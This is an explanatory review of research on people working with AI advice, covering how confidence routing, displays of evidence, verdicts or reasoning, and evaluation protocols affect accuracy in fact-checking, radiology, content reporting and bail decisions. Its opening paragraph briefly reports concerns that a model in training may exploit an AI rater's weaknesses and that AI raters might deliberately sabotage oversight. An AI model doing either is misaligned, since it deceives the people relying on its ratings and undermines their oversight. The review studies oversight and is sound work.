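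Jain and colleagues study amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that are better than people at the task. The simplest alternative is to let an AI do all the rating, but Xu and colleagues warn that an AI rater may share the blind spots of the system it checks, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the rater's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues add that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the process. Developers who rely on AI raters still need human judgements to train and test them.

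Routing by confidence doesn't catch the errors the AI makes when it is confident. At 89.3% accuracy, about 205 of Jain and colleagues' 1,918 labels were still wrong. People made roughly 80 of these errors. The AI made the other 125 or so on sentences where it was confident, so nobody would have reviewed them under this policy.

The errors that routers miss may also be among the more dangerous. Shi and colleagues tested three routers, one based on agreement between the AI's answers and two on the content of the question. On three datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe robot tasks, about 59% of the corrections people could have made were missed by all three routers. On the other five datasets, the figure was 3% to 4%.

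## What the AI should show the person who decides

Designers have to choose what the AI shows the person who decides, whether a router sends that person only some cases or people decide every case themselves. The AI could show an answer, the reasons for it, the sources it found, or nothing. A display can lead people to accept right answers they would have missed and wrong answers they would have avoided, so a small average effect can hide two large effects that nearly cancel out.

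### Ten versions of one fact-check

Jain and colleagues compared the most displays. They tested them on the 280 sentences where their fact-checking AI was least confident, and the AI was right on only 60.5% of these. They built the displays from the AI's search results, the passages it quoted as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence.

The sample display is about strawberries and vitamin C. The AI quotes one page that lists the recommended intake for adults as 40 mg a day and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries. A rater who sees only this evidence has to work out whether strawberries are a good source. The full display also shows the AI's conclusion on this, along with the label "Accurate" and a confidence of 95%.

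Eight groups saw different combinations of these parts. A ninth saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts, and a tenth worked unaided. Each group had about 70 people, and nobody was in more than one. Every aided group read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
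| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart in the paper shows unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong AI answers.

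The display of search results with evidence was the only one that clearly beat working unaided. It raised accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped even more where the AI was right, but it also made raters much more likely to repeat the AI's errors. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had a similar drawback. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

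If the AI is right on a share p of the cases shown, the overall effect of a display is

change in accuracy = p × (change where the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change where the AI is wrong).

The display with reasoning and verdicts produces a gain of about 2.4 points (0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5), compared with about 5.8 points for evidence alone (0.605 × 8.0 + 0.395 × 2.5).

Jain and colleagues suggest that showing evidence without the AI's verdict was safe because an AI can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who reads the quotations can then reach the right answer, and has no verdict to copy. But the AI chooses what to quote, so the evidence is not neutral.

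The two opposed fact-checks may have failed for practical reasons. They contained twice as much text as any other display, so raters may have skipped much of it, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides. Raters took longer with every display than they did unaided, and longest with search results alone.

### Raters who had practised

Routing the low-confidence sentences to raters who saw the evidence gave the 91.3% mentioned in the previous section, compared with 89.3% for routing them to unaided raters. Part of that gain probably came from practice, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the evidence-aided ratings came from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part.

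A further round supports this explanation. By then, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing evidence no longer made a clear difference. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters.

| What practised raters saw | Accuracy after routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
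| Everything except confidence | 89.3% |
| Everything | 88.9% |

All four results are still above the 87.7% that the AI scored alone. But if a project had tested its display on new raters and kept using it, a few months later it would have been paying for longer rating times with little or no gain in accuracy.

More motivated raters may also need evidence less. When Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, evidence-aided raters scored 72.4% and unaided ones 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts, but it seemed to help unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, where their accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%.

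### Several possible answers

Showing people a short list of possible answers might keep them thinking when a single answer would mislead them. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Individual accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%.

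Most of this improvement came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The questions the AI got right made up fewer than four in ten but accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The list helped where it made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text, but on tedious tasks people used it to avoid doing the work.

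The improvement also did not raise the combined system's best score over all the questions. With routing, that score was 69.3% whether or not people saw the two answers, because the routers left at least nine in ten questions to the AI.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of deference by showing raters up to three answers from Claude Sonnet in random order and hiding the model's confidence. With the list, the accuracy of the majority label from three raters fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, at 61.7% with the list and 62.5% without it.

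When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another option on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on a deception test and 16% of the time on a test about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred.

In one of the deception items, a chatbot answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it said it didn't have that information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, which matched the label. Sonnet's list included that reading but also the argument that the chatbot was being truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

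These comparisons are between separate groups of raters. Shi and colleagues call them observational because they cannot establish from their records that they assigned raters at random. The groups could have differed in ability, but that would not easily explain why the aided group did better on the items the AI got right and much worse on the items the AI got wrong.

### Splitting the task into parts

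An AI can also break a question into smaller ones, answer those it is confident about, and leave the rest to the person, who then spends time only where help is needed. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts. People received only the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined all the partial answers into a final one.

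| Question set | Change in accuracy from splitting |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | +25 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +18 points |
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | +10 points |
| Three deception-detection sets | 0 points |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | −41.7 points |

The individual figures are rough because the low-confidence group included only about 15 GPQA questions and 30 QuALITY questions. The reason for the failure on deception is clearer. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

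Shi and colleagues had Gemini explain how each part related to the overall question and fill in answers that raters could edit. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing the AI's opinion one part at a time. In one item, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user worried about how streaming had changed art. Gemini's parts included which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and which was better overall, and it had filled in "Option B" for both. All three raters who saw these answers chose B, while the user and all three unaided raters had preferred A.

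Withholding the AI's final answer can also cause errors. Another item asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini had the right answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, but the display showed only the parts. Each of the three raters started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and each chose a different wrong director.

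In Shi and colleagues' household-robot task, raters who got help missed serious safety errors more often. Unaided raters judged detailed unsafe plans correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw a list of answers and 84.9% for those who saw the task in parts. Both kinds of help improved accuracy on safe plans.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The AI's reasoning might be more useful to specialists, who know enough to check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, or step-by-step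 reasoning from GPT-4 leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Share who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the list, the column shows how often radiologists gave the first diagnosis on it when that diagnosis was wrong.

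Radiologists who saw the list usually followed its top item even when it was wrong, although doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so people stop considering anything else.

One explanation for the success of step-by-step reasoning is that it helps radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. The comparison with a list of possible diagnoses supports this, but the comparison with a single diagnosis doesn't. Radiologists shown the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown only a single diagnosis, but they followed correct ones more often, in 91–94% of cases compared with 81–90%. The reasoning seems to have made correct advice more convincing without helping radiologists recognise wrong advice.

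The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, with GPT-4 getting one more diagnosis right out of 20 than when it was asked for a single answer. Radiologists shown the reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the AI was right. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning, and the list group scored slightly higher (95.8% compared with 94.0%). They point out that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most. GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists.

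### Arguments for and against

The AI can also argue for and against several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people reporting illegal posts. EU law requires platforms to let users report such posts, and the users have to say why the post is illegal. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to match each illegal post to the right provision of German law.

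A third of the participants had no AI help, a third saw one recommended provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each person with AI help, the advice was right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| AI's advice | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The 28-point difference on wrong advice is far too large to be chance. The difference of almost five points on right advice could be chance, but the study was too imprecise to show that the two formats were equally good. People who saw arguments for and against took about half a minute longer per report, and coders rated their written reasons no better.

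Balanced arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement instead of hate speech. When the wrong provision was plainly irrelevant, people who saw a single recommendation often noticed the error. The researchers gave the wrong provision the strongest supporting arguments, so participants could not find the answer just by picking the best-supported provision. But many of the alternatives had only brief or placeholder arguments, so a display with good arguments for every provision might work differently.

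This only partly conflicts with the failure of the two opposed fact-checks in Jain and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, when the AI was wrong, people who saw opposing arguments did much better than people who saw one reasoned verdict. When the AI was right, the opposed fact-checks lost nearly all the benefit of good advice, while the legal arguments kept most of it, perhaps because they were shorter and easier to compare.

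### The effort of disagreeing

The work people have to do after rejecting a suggestion can also matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact written these suggestions. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

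People who had to enter the right figure when they marked an error rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark errors, but the difference disappeared in models that accounted for age, attitudes and time spent. Because extra work discourages people from rejecting right and wrong suggestions alike, it would probably help more if the AI were more reliable. This one was wrong on four of the seven tables that counted.

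People who disliked AI and automation were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped because more than half of the suggestions were wrong, but it might not have helped with an AI that was usually right. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor a run of right or wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference.

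People were much worse at catching errors that required knowledge of the task. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

### When it pays to show the answer

Showing people the AI's answer can be better than hiding it. It draws their answers towards the AI's, which is useful if the AI is better than they are on the cases they see.

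| Study and cases | People alone | AI alone | People shown the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, all items (top three answers) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Jain and colleagues, low-confidence sentences, first raters | 67.3% | 60.5% | 69.8% |
| Jain and colleagues, the same sentences, practised raters | 74.1% | 60.5% | 70.0% |

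AI help produced a clear gain where the AI was furthest ahead of people and a clear loss where it was furthest behind. Results can differ just as much within a single study. On Shi and colleagues' 58 test questions about bias and fairness, people scored 37.9% alone and 69.0% when they saw Sonnet's list of answers, while Sonnet itself scored 84.5%. On factual questions, the same kind of list lowered accuracy by 26 points. The Sonnet that wrote those lists could not search the web, so people were choosing among answers it had produced from memory.

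This would explain why the fullest display became harmful after raters had practised. Better raters had more correct answers to lose by following the AI on sentences it got wrong. It also fits the radiologists' results, since they benefited from seeing the reasoning given with a diagnosis, and the AI was more accurate than they were.

The formula given earlier can estimate how often the AI must be right before a different display works better. If raters kept the habits of Jain and colleagues' first groups, the display with reasoning and verdicts would do better than evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the cases shown. In the legal study, a single recommendation would do better than balanced arguments above about 86%, if we take the uncertain five-point difference at face value. Raters' habits would probably change with the AI's reliability, so these figures are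 rough. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

On those sentences, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. Showing people the AI's answer there makes sense mainly if the law or the organisation requires a person to decide every case. If a router can send such cases to the AI, people decide only the cases where its answer is least reliable, and it is safer to show them evidence than the answer.

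Routing also removes much of the benefit of a persuasive display but leaves some of the harm. Shi and colleagues compared combined systems that used aided individual raters with ones that used unaided individual raters. When the AI was right, help made little difference because the router usually kept the AI's answer anyway. When the AI was wrong, the system was 7.2 points less accurate with raters who saw the list of answers than with unaided raters. With raters who saw the task in parts, it was 1.7 points less accurate, which could be chance, but those raters had also become more confident, so the router chose their answers more often.

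## How to test whether the collaboration works

Advice that helps new raters can harm experienced ones, and a display that works on one set of cases can fail on another. An organisation therefore has to test its own people with its own AI rather than rely on someone else's average result. For example, a hospital might want to know whether its radiologists should see an AI's reading of each scan before they write their report.

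### A protocol in seven steps

1. Decide where the ground truth comes from before anyone answers a case. A biopsy, a panel's verdict and a patient's later health can give different answers for the same scan, and a team that chooses among them afterwards can pick the one that favours its product. The name of a task often hides this choice. In the experiments that Lai and colleagues surveyed, "predicting reoffending" could mean any rearrest within two years, a violent rearrest, or the probability of a crime or a missed court date before trial. If people supply the labels, they shouldn't see the AI's answers first, because AI suggestions pull labels towards the AI.

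2. Measure the person alone, the AI alone and the aided person on the same cases, since separate sets may differ in difficulty. The hospital could split its radiologists at random into two groups and its scans into two halves. One group gets the AI's advice on the first half only, and the other on the second half only. Every scan then gets both kinds of reading, and nobody sees a scan twice. The drawback is that nobody gives a first answer on the aided scans, so the hospital can't tell which answers the advice changed. Asking for a first answer would solve this, but might make radiologists more attached to it.

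3. Compare the aided person with the better of the other two, as well as with the unaided person. This takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose aided radiologists overrule a stronger AI on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and are right in 55 of them. They finish one percentage point ahead of the AI, but the standard error of that difference is also about one point, so it could easily be chance. To have a good chance of detecting a true gain of this size, the hospital would need roughly 8,000 cases. The separate answers also allow it to score simple rules at no extra cost. Campagner and colleagues discuss calling a scan positive only if both the person and the AI do, which can suit rare diseases, or if either does, which can suit common ones.

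4. Report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, because advice often helps on the first group and does harm on the second. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a test of 200 scans contains only about ten of its errors. The hospital can add more, but must then weight the results. If aided radiologists score 96% where the AI is right and 40% where it is wrong, a test with equal numbers of each gives 68%. At the AI's real error rate, the expected score is 0.95 × 96 + 0.05 × 40, or 93.2%. This assumes that the extra errors don't make people trust the AI less than they would at work.

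5. Use the people and stakes of the real setting. Some of the experiments in Lai and colleagues' survey asked participants to recommend medicine for aliens or estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture. Anyone can do such tasks, and researchers can control what participants know beforehand, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

6. Repeat the test as people and models change. Practice removed the benefit of showing evidence to Jain and colleagues' raters. An update to the AI can also move its errors to different cases, so that what people have learned about when to doubt it no longer applies, even if its average accuracy has gone up.

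7. Count time and cost. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost from the gain:

net gain = (error of the better one alone − error of the pair) − λc

Here c is the amount of resources used in working together, for example in minutes, and λ is the smallest reduction in error that the organisation would accept for each unit of c. If a pair makes 20 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than the AI alone and needs two minutes of a radiologist's time per scan, each avoided error takes 100 minutes. A hospital might willingly spend that long to catch a cancer, but a website sorting spam would not spend it to avoid one error. Ferrario and colleagues want organisations to publish and justify their λ, because without it readers can't interpret claims that a collaboration is worthwhile.

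Ordinary hospital records rarely contain the data these steps require. Ferrario and colleagues point out that measuring an AI's accuracy requires only its outputs and the right answers, while measuring complementarity also requires the person's own answer, the final answer, and a record of how the person used the AI.

### When the labels are wrong

Even a careful comparison can put the worse judge first if the ground truth contains errors. Suppose a hospital scores yes-or-no readings against majority labels that are wrong on 6% of cases. The AI is truly right on 96% of cases, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

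0.96 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.06 = 90.5%

Suppose a radiologist gets 10% of cases wrong and shares all of the majority's errors, perhaps because everyone trained at the same hospital. On 6% of all cases, the majority label is wrong in the same way, so the radiologist's answer is scored as right and only the other 4% count as errors.

| | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90% | 96% |
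| AI | 96% | 90.5% |
| A perfect AI | 100% | 94% |

The radiologist is six points worse than the AI but appears to be more than five points better. Even an AI that made no mistakes would score below the radiologist.

The same labels would make good advice look harmful. If the AI persuaded the radiologist to give the right answer on half of the mislabelled cases, the radiologist's true accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%, but their score against those labels would fall from 96% to 93%.

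If the hospital knows how often its labels are wrong, it can try to correct the scores. When errors are independent, a measured score m and a label error rate e imply a true accuracy of

(m − e) / (1 − 2e).

For the AI this gives (0.905 − 0.06) / 0.88, or 96%, which is correct. For the radiologist it gives an impossible 102%, which shows that the radiologist's errors overlap with the errors in the labels. With a smaller overlap, the formula could give a plausible but wrong figure, so better labels are still needed.

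Experts can improve the labels by re-examining doubtful cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI disagrees with the label on about 95 and is right in 58 of them, so experts who reviewed those 95 could find nearly all of the 60 wrong labels. If they reviewed only the 40 cases where the radiologist disagrees with the label, they would find none. But reviewing only the AI's disagreements misses any errors the AI shares with the labels, and there may be many if developers trained it on similar labels. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of cases on which everyone agrees, without knowing which answer came from the AI.

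Later outcomes, such as those from the years of follow-up in the large prostate study by Twilt and colleagues, don't depend on anyone's reading of the scan. But they take time to appear, and the hospital may have replaced the AI by then. Treatment can also change the outcome.

Where no single standard is clearly right, the hospital can score all judgments against several. For example, it can compare readings of a knee X-ray with both a radiologist's grade and the patient's report of pain. If the AI beats radiologists on one but not the other, the hospital should report both results, since an average would hide the difference.

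Some questions, such as whether a joke is funny, may have no correct label. Ying and colleagues asked participants for a rating from 0 to 100 and, separately, for their confidence in it. A researcher can then distinguish someone who is sure that a remark is only mildly supportive from someone who can't decide.

### A hospital rollout with no recorded truth

Hospitals that already use AI may have thousands of decisions on file but no independent record of which were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 chest scans read by 389 radiologists in one US hospital system. Doctors ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites started using an AI that marks each scan as showing a clot or not.

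The AI's reading is on record for 53,880 scans:

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI found a clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI found no clot** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The radiologists and the AI agreed on 96.7% of scans, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Because clots are uncommon, two readers who flagged scans at random, at the same rates as the radiologists and the AI, would agree on 81%.

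Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative readings but only 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative readings more readily. That may be so, but the table shows about as many disagreements with negative readings as with positive ones. The agreement rate is lower for positive readings mostly because there are far fewer of them.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive readings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned from later results that the AI was usually right, or drifted into deferring to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, and add that fear of liability for a missed clot could also explain the drop.

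The rejection rate alone can't show whether radiologists' decisions got much better or much worse. Suppose the AI reports a clot on 100 scans, and radiologists go from rejecting 30 of these reports to rejecting 12. If 12 of the reports are false, the radiologists may have stopped dismissing 18 real clots. If 30 are false, they may have started accepting 18 false alarms.

The hospital can't rely on published accuracy figures for similar systems either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. An AI with those figures would flag at least 14% of scans, however rare clots were. This one flagged 10.7%, so its error rates must be different, and the hospital would have to measure them.

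Follow-up scans provide some evidence. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days.

| First scan | Both found a clot on the second scan | Both found none | Only the radiologist found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 31% | 65% | 4% |

The second scan doesn't reliably show who was right about the first, because a treated clot may have disappeared by then and a new one may have formed in a patient who had none. The results are therefore only weak evidence that radiologists were wrong in about half of the cases where they found a clot and the AI didn't (first row), and right to reject about two-thirds of these AI findings (second row). The percentages are consistent with only 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second. Patients who return within a month are also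 unusual, and the radiologist could see the AI's reading on the second scan too, so agreement there isn't independent confirmation.

The figures on workload and deaths are just as hard to interpret. The average radiologist's monthly scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI may have improved the workflow, such as by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so reordering the queue can't have saved much time. Staffing and demand also changed.

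In the data from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, an increase of more than five standard errors, while deaths within a year barely changed. They describe mortality as roughly unchanged. These figures don't adjust for differences between patients. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the increase isn't evidence that the AI did harm. But it also makes it hard to cite unchanged mortality as evidence that the AI was safe.

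The sites started using the AI at different times, so researchers can get better evidence by comparing sites that already had it with sites that didn't in the same month. This controls for changes that affected every site. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to make this comparison and to use the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. Independent specialists could also reread the roughly 1,800 scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed, along with a sample of the rest.

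### What an ideal user would score

When the correct answers are known and a person using the AI scores below the AI alone, the test should measure how much better anyone could have done. The perfect chooser from the first section is too demanding a standard because it knows the right answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use an ideal user who sees only what the real person saw, namely the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This user knows how often each answer is right in similar cases and picks the more reliable one.

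Suppose the 240 disagreements in the invented table of 1,000 fact-checks are of two kinds that a rater can recognise:

| Kind of sentence | Disagreements | AI right | Rater right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines several facts | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Needs one simple search | 90 | 40 | 50 |

The ideal user follows the AI on the first kind and the rater on the second. That gives 130 + 50 right answers, plus the 680 that both had right, for a score of 86%. With only these clues, the pair could beat the AI's 85% by at most one point, compared with seven for the perfect chooser.

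The aided rater in the first section scored 81% and followed the AI in 160 of the 240 disagreements. An ideal user who also followed it exactly 160 times would do so on all 150 sentences that combine several facts and on ten of the others, and would score 85.9%. The rater lost 0.1 points by following the AI slightly too often and 4.9 points by following it on the wrong sentences. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. Telling this rater to trust the AI less in general would achieve almost nothing, whereas learning to recognise the two kinds of sentence could recover nearly all of the loss.

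Guo and colleagues object that counting individual mistakes doesn't distinguish a reasonable choice that turned out badly from a foolish one. Following the AI when it has an 87% chance of being right is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. If every mistake is counted, the rater's 50 accepted wrong answers and 60 rejected right ones look like a serious problem with both over-reliance and under-reliance.

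Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so far ahead that even the ideal user barely beat it, which means the experiment could hardly have produced complementarity. In Bansal and colleagues' study of law-school admission questions, people with AI help achieved complementarity, but gained only a small part of what the ideal user would have. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much, and people did follow it somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss. In the third study, on rearrests, people did better when they stated a probability than when they had to answer yes or no.

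The ideal score is difficult to estimate when every case is different. If each text appears only once in a test, a computer can memorise the right answer for each one, and the estimate then assumes an ideal user who always chooses correctly. Guo and colleagues use this generous estimate for their main results. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases and checks the resulting rules on held-back cases. The true ideal lies between the two estimates, so the size of the missed gain is less certain than its cause. The method also covers only a choice between two existing answers, so it does not count the benefit when a person finds a third.

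The same approach can help an organisation choose an AI. Amin and colleagues define an AI's marginal value to a person as the value of the AI's and the person's information together minus the value of the person's information alone. If a new model is more accurate only on cases the person already handles well, its marginal value is hardly higher than the old model's. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives a way to measure how much information the person's decisions contain that the AI has not used, and how much the AI's contain that the person has not used. A hospital choosing between two AIs could test which adds more to what its radiologists already know, rather than assume that the more accurate one does.

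### When the decision hides the outcome

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a judge who requires cash bail doesn't learn how the defendant would have behaved without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label.

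Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, got around part of this problem with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decided whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. A simple algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a crime, and these ratings are used to produce a recommendation. For each of 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly decided whether the judge would see the assessment.

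A judge can wrongly release someone who then commits a crime, or wrongly require bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind of error is visible in the records. But random assignment means that the groups with and without the advice should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. Each of those people is either rightly released or wrongly given bail, so if the advice increases the share rightly released, it must reduce the share wrongly given bail by the same amount.

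Some invented figures for 1,000 defendants in each group show how this works:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved well | 600 | 615 |
| Released, committed a crime | 150 | 145 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 240 |

With advice, judges rightly released 15 more people per 1,000 cases, so they must have wrongly required bail from 15 fewer. They also released five fewer people who went on to commit a crime. The advice therefore prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors is unknown. This calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about a bad score and this changed the defendant's behaviour.

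In the real experiment, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 5.6 percentage points more often, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in their error rate.

Evaluating the algorithm alone is harder, because it never made the decisions. Where the judge released someone, the outcome shows whether the algorithm would have been right. Where both chose bail, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. The hard cases are those where the judge set bail and the algorithm would not have, about 9% of cases when judges worked without it. The researchers can assume first that all of these people would have behaved well if released, and then that none would, which gives a range for the difference between the judge and the algorithm. The more often they agree, the narrower the range.

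The algorithm alone and Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same short list of facts, would both have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. The data were interim, and neither system represents the best current AI. The judges also had a hearing, while Llama 3 had only the list, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences in skill.

The result can depend on how much weight each kind of error gets. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm while varying the weight of an unnecessary bail decision relative to a wrong release. When the outcome was a violent crime, they could conclude that judges did better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrong release. For a missed court date, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below those weights, they couldn't conclude that either did better.

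This method has a further limitation. It judges every decision by what would happen if the person were released without bail. Someone who would commit a crime with or without bail counts as a correct bail decision, although the bail prevents nothing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, therefore consider both possible outcomes and divide defendants into four types:

- safe: no new arrest either way
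- preventable: a new arrest only without bail
- backlash: a new arrest only with bail
- hopeless: a new arrest either way.

A court or legislature can then assign a value to each decision for each type, for instance by treating bail as useful only for the preventable group. Nobody can observe a defendant's type, since each person gets only one decision. But if the values for the two possible outcomes are additive, researchers can still estimate the average value of a set of decisions.

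That estimate needs the stronger assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Imai and colleagues consider this plausible in their Utah trial of 9,855 cases, because the judges decided from files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' written accounts. The assumption would be much harder to defend in a hospital, where a doctor has also seen and talked to the patient.

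The two trials also show why a local test is necessary. In Wisconsin, the algorithm's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions. In more than half of all cases in Utah, the algorithm recommended release but judges working without it required cash bail. Each area converts the risk scores into recommendations in its own way, so the same tool can push judges toward harsher decisions in one place and more lenient ones in another.

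### Whether beating both is the right target

The third step of the protocol is a test for complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is the wrong goal, though still worth measuring. Their simplest argument is that no pair can outscore a perfect AI, so complementarity would be impossible, yet a person who always accepted that AI's answers would make excellent decisions.

One proposal is to ask whether the person and the AI form a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives good enough answers in the cases where people use it. A patient who wasn't there when the doctor consulted the AI, and can't check the diagnosis, would have reason to accept it if the process behind it is reliable. A record of complementarity is one piece of evidence of reliability. Other evidence includes whether the task measures the right thing, whether the tool has passed tests under the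 conditions in which people use it, and whether anyone monitors errors, trains the users and manages updates.

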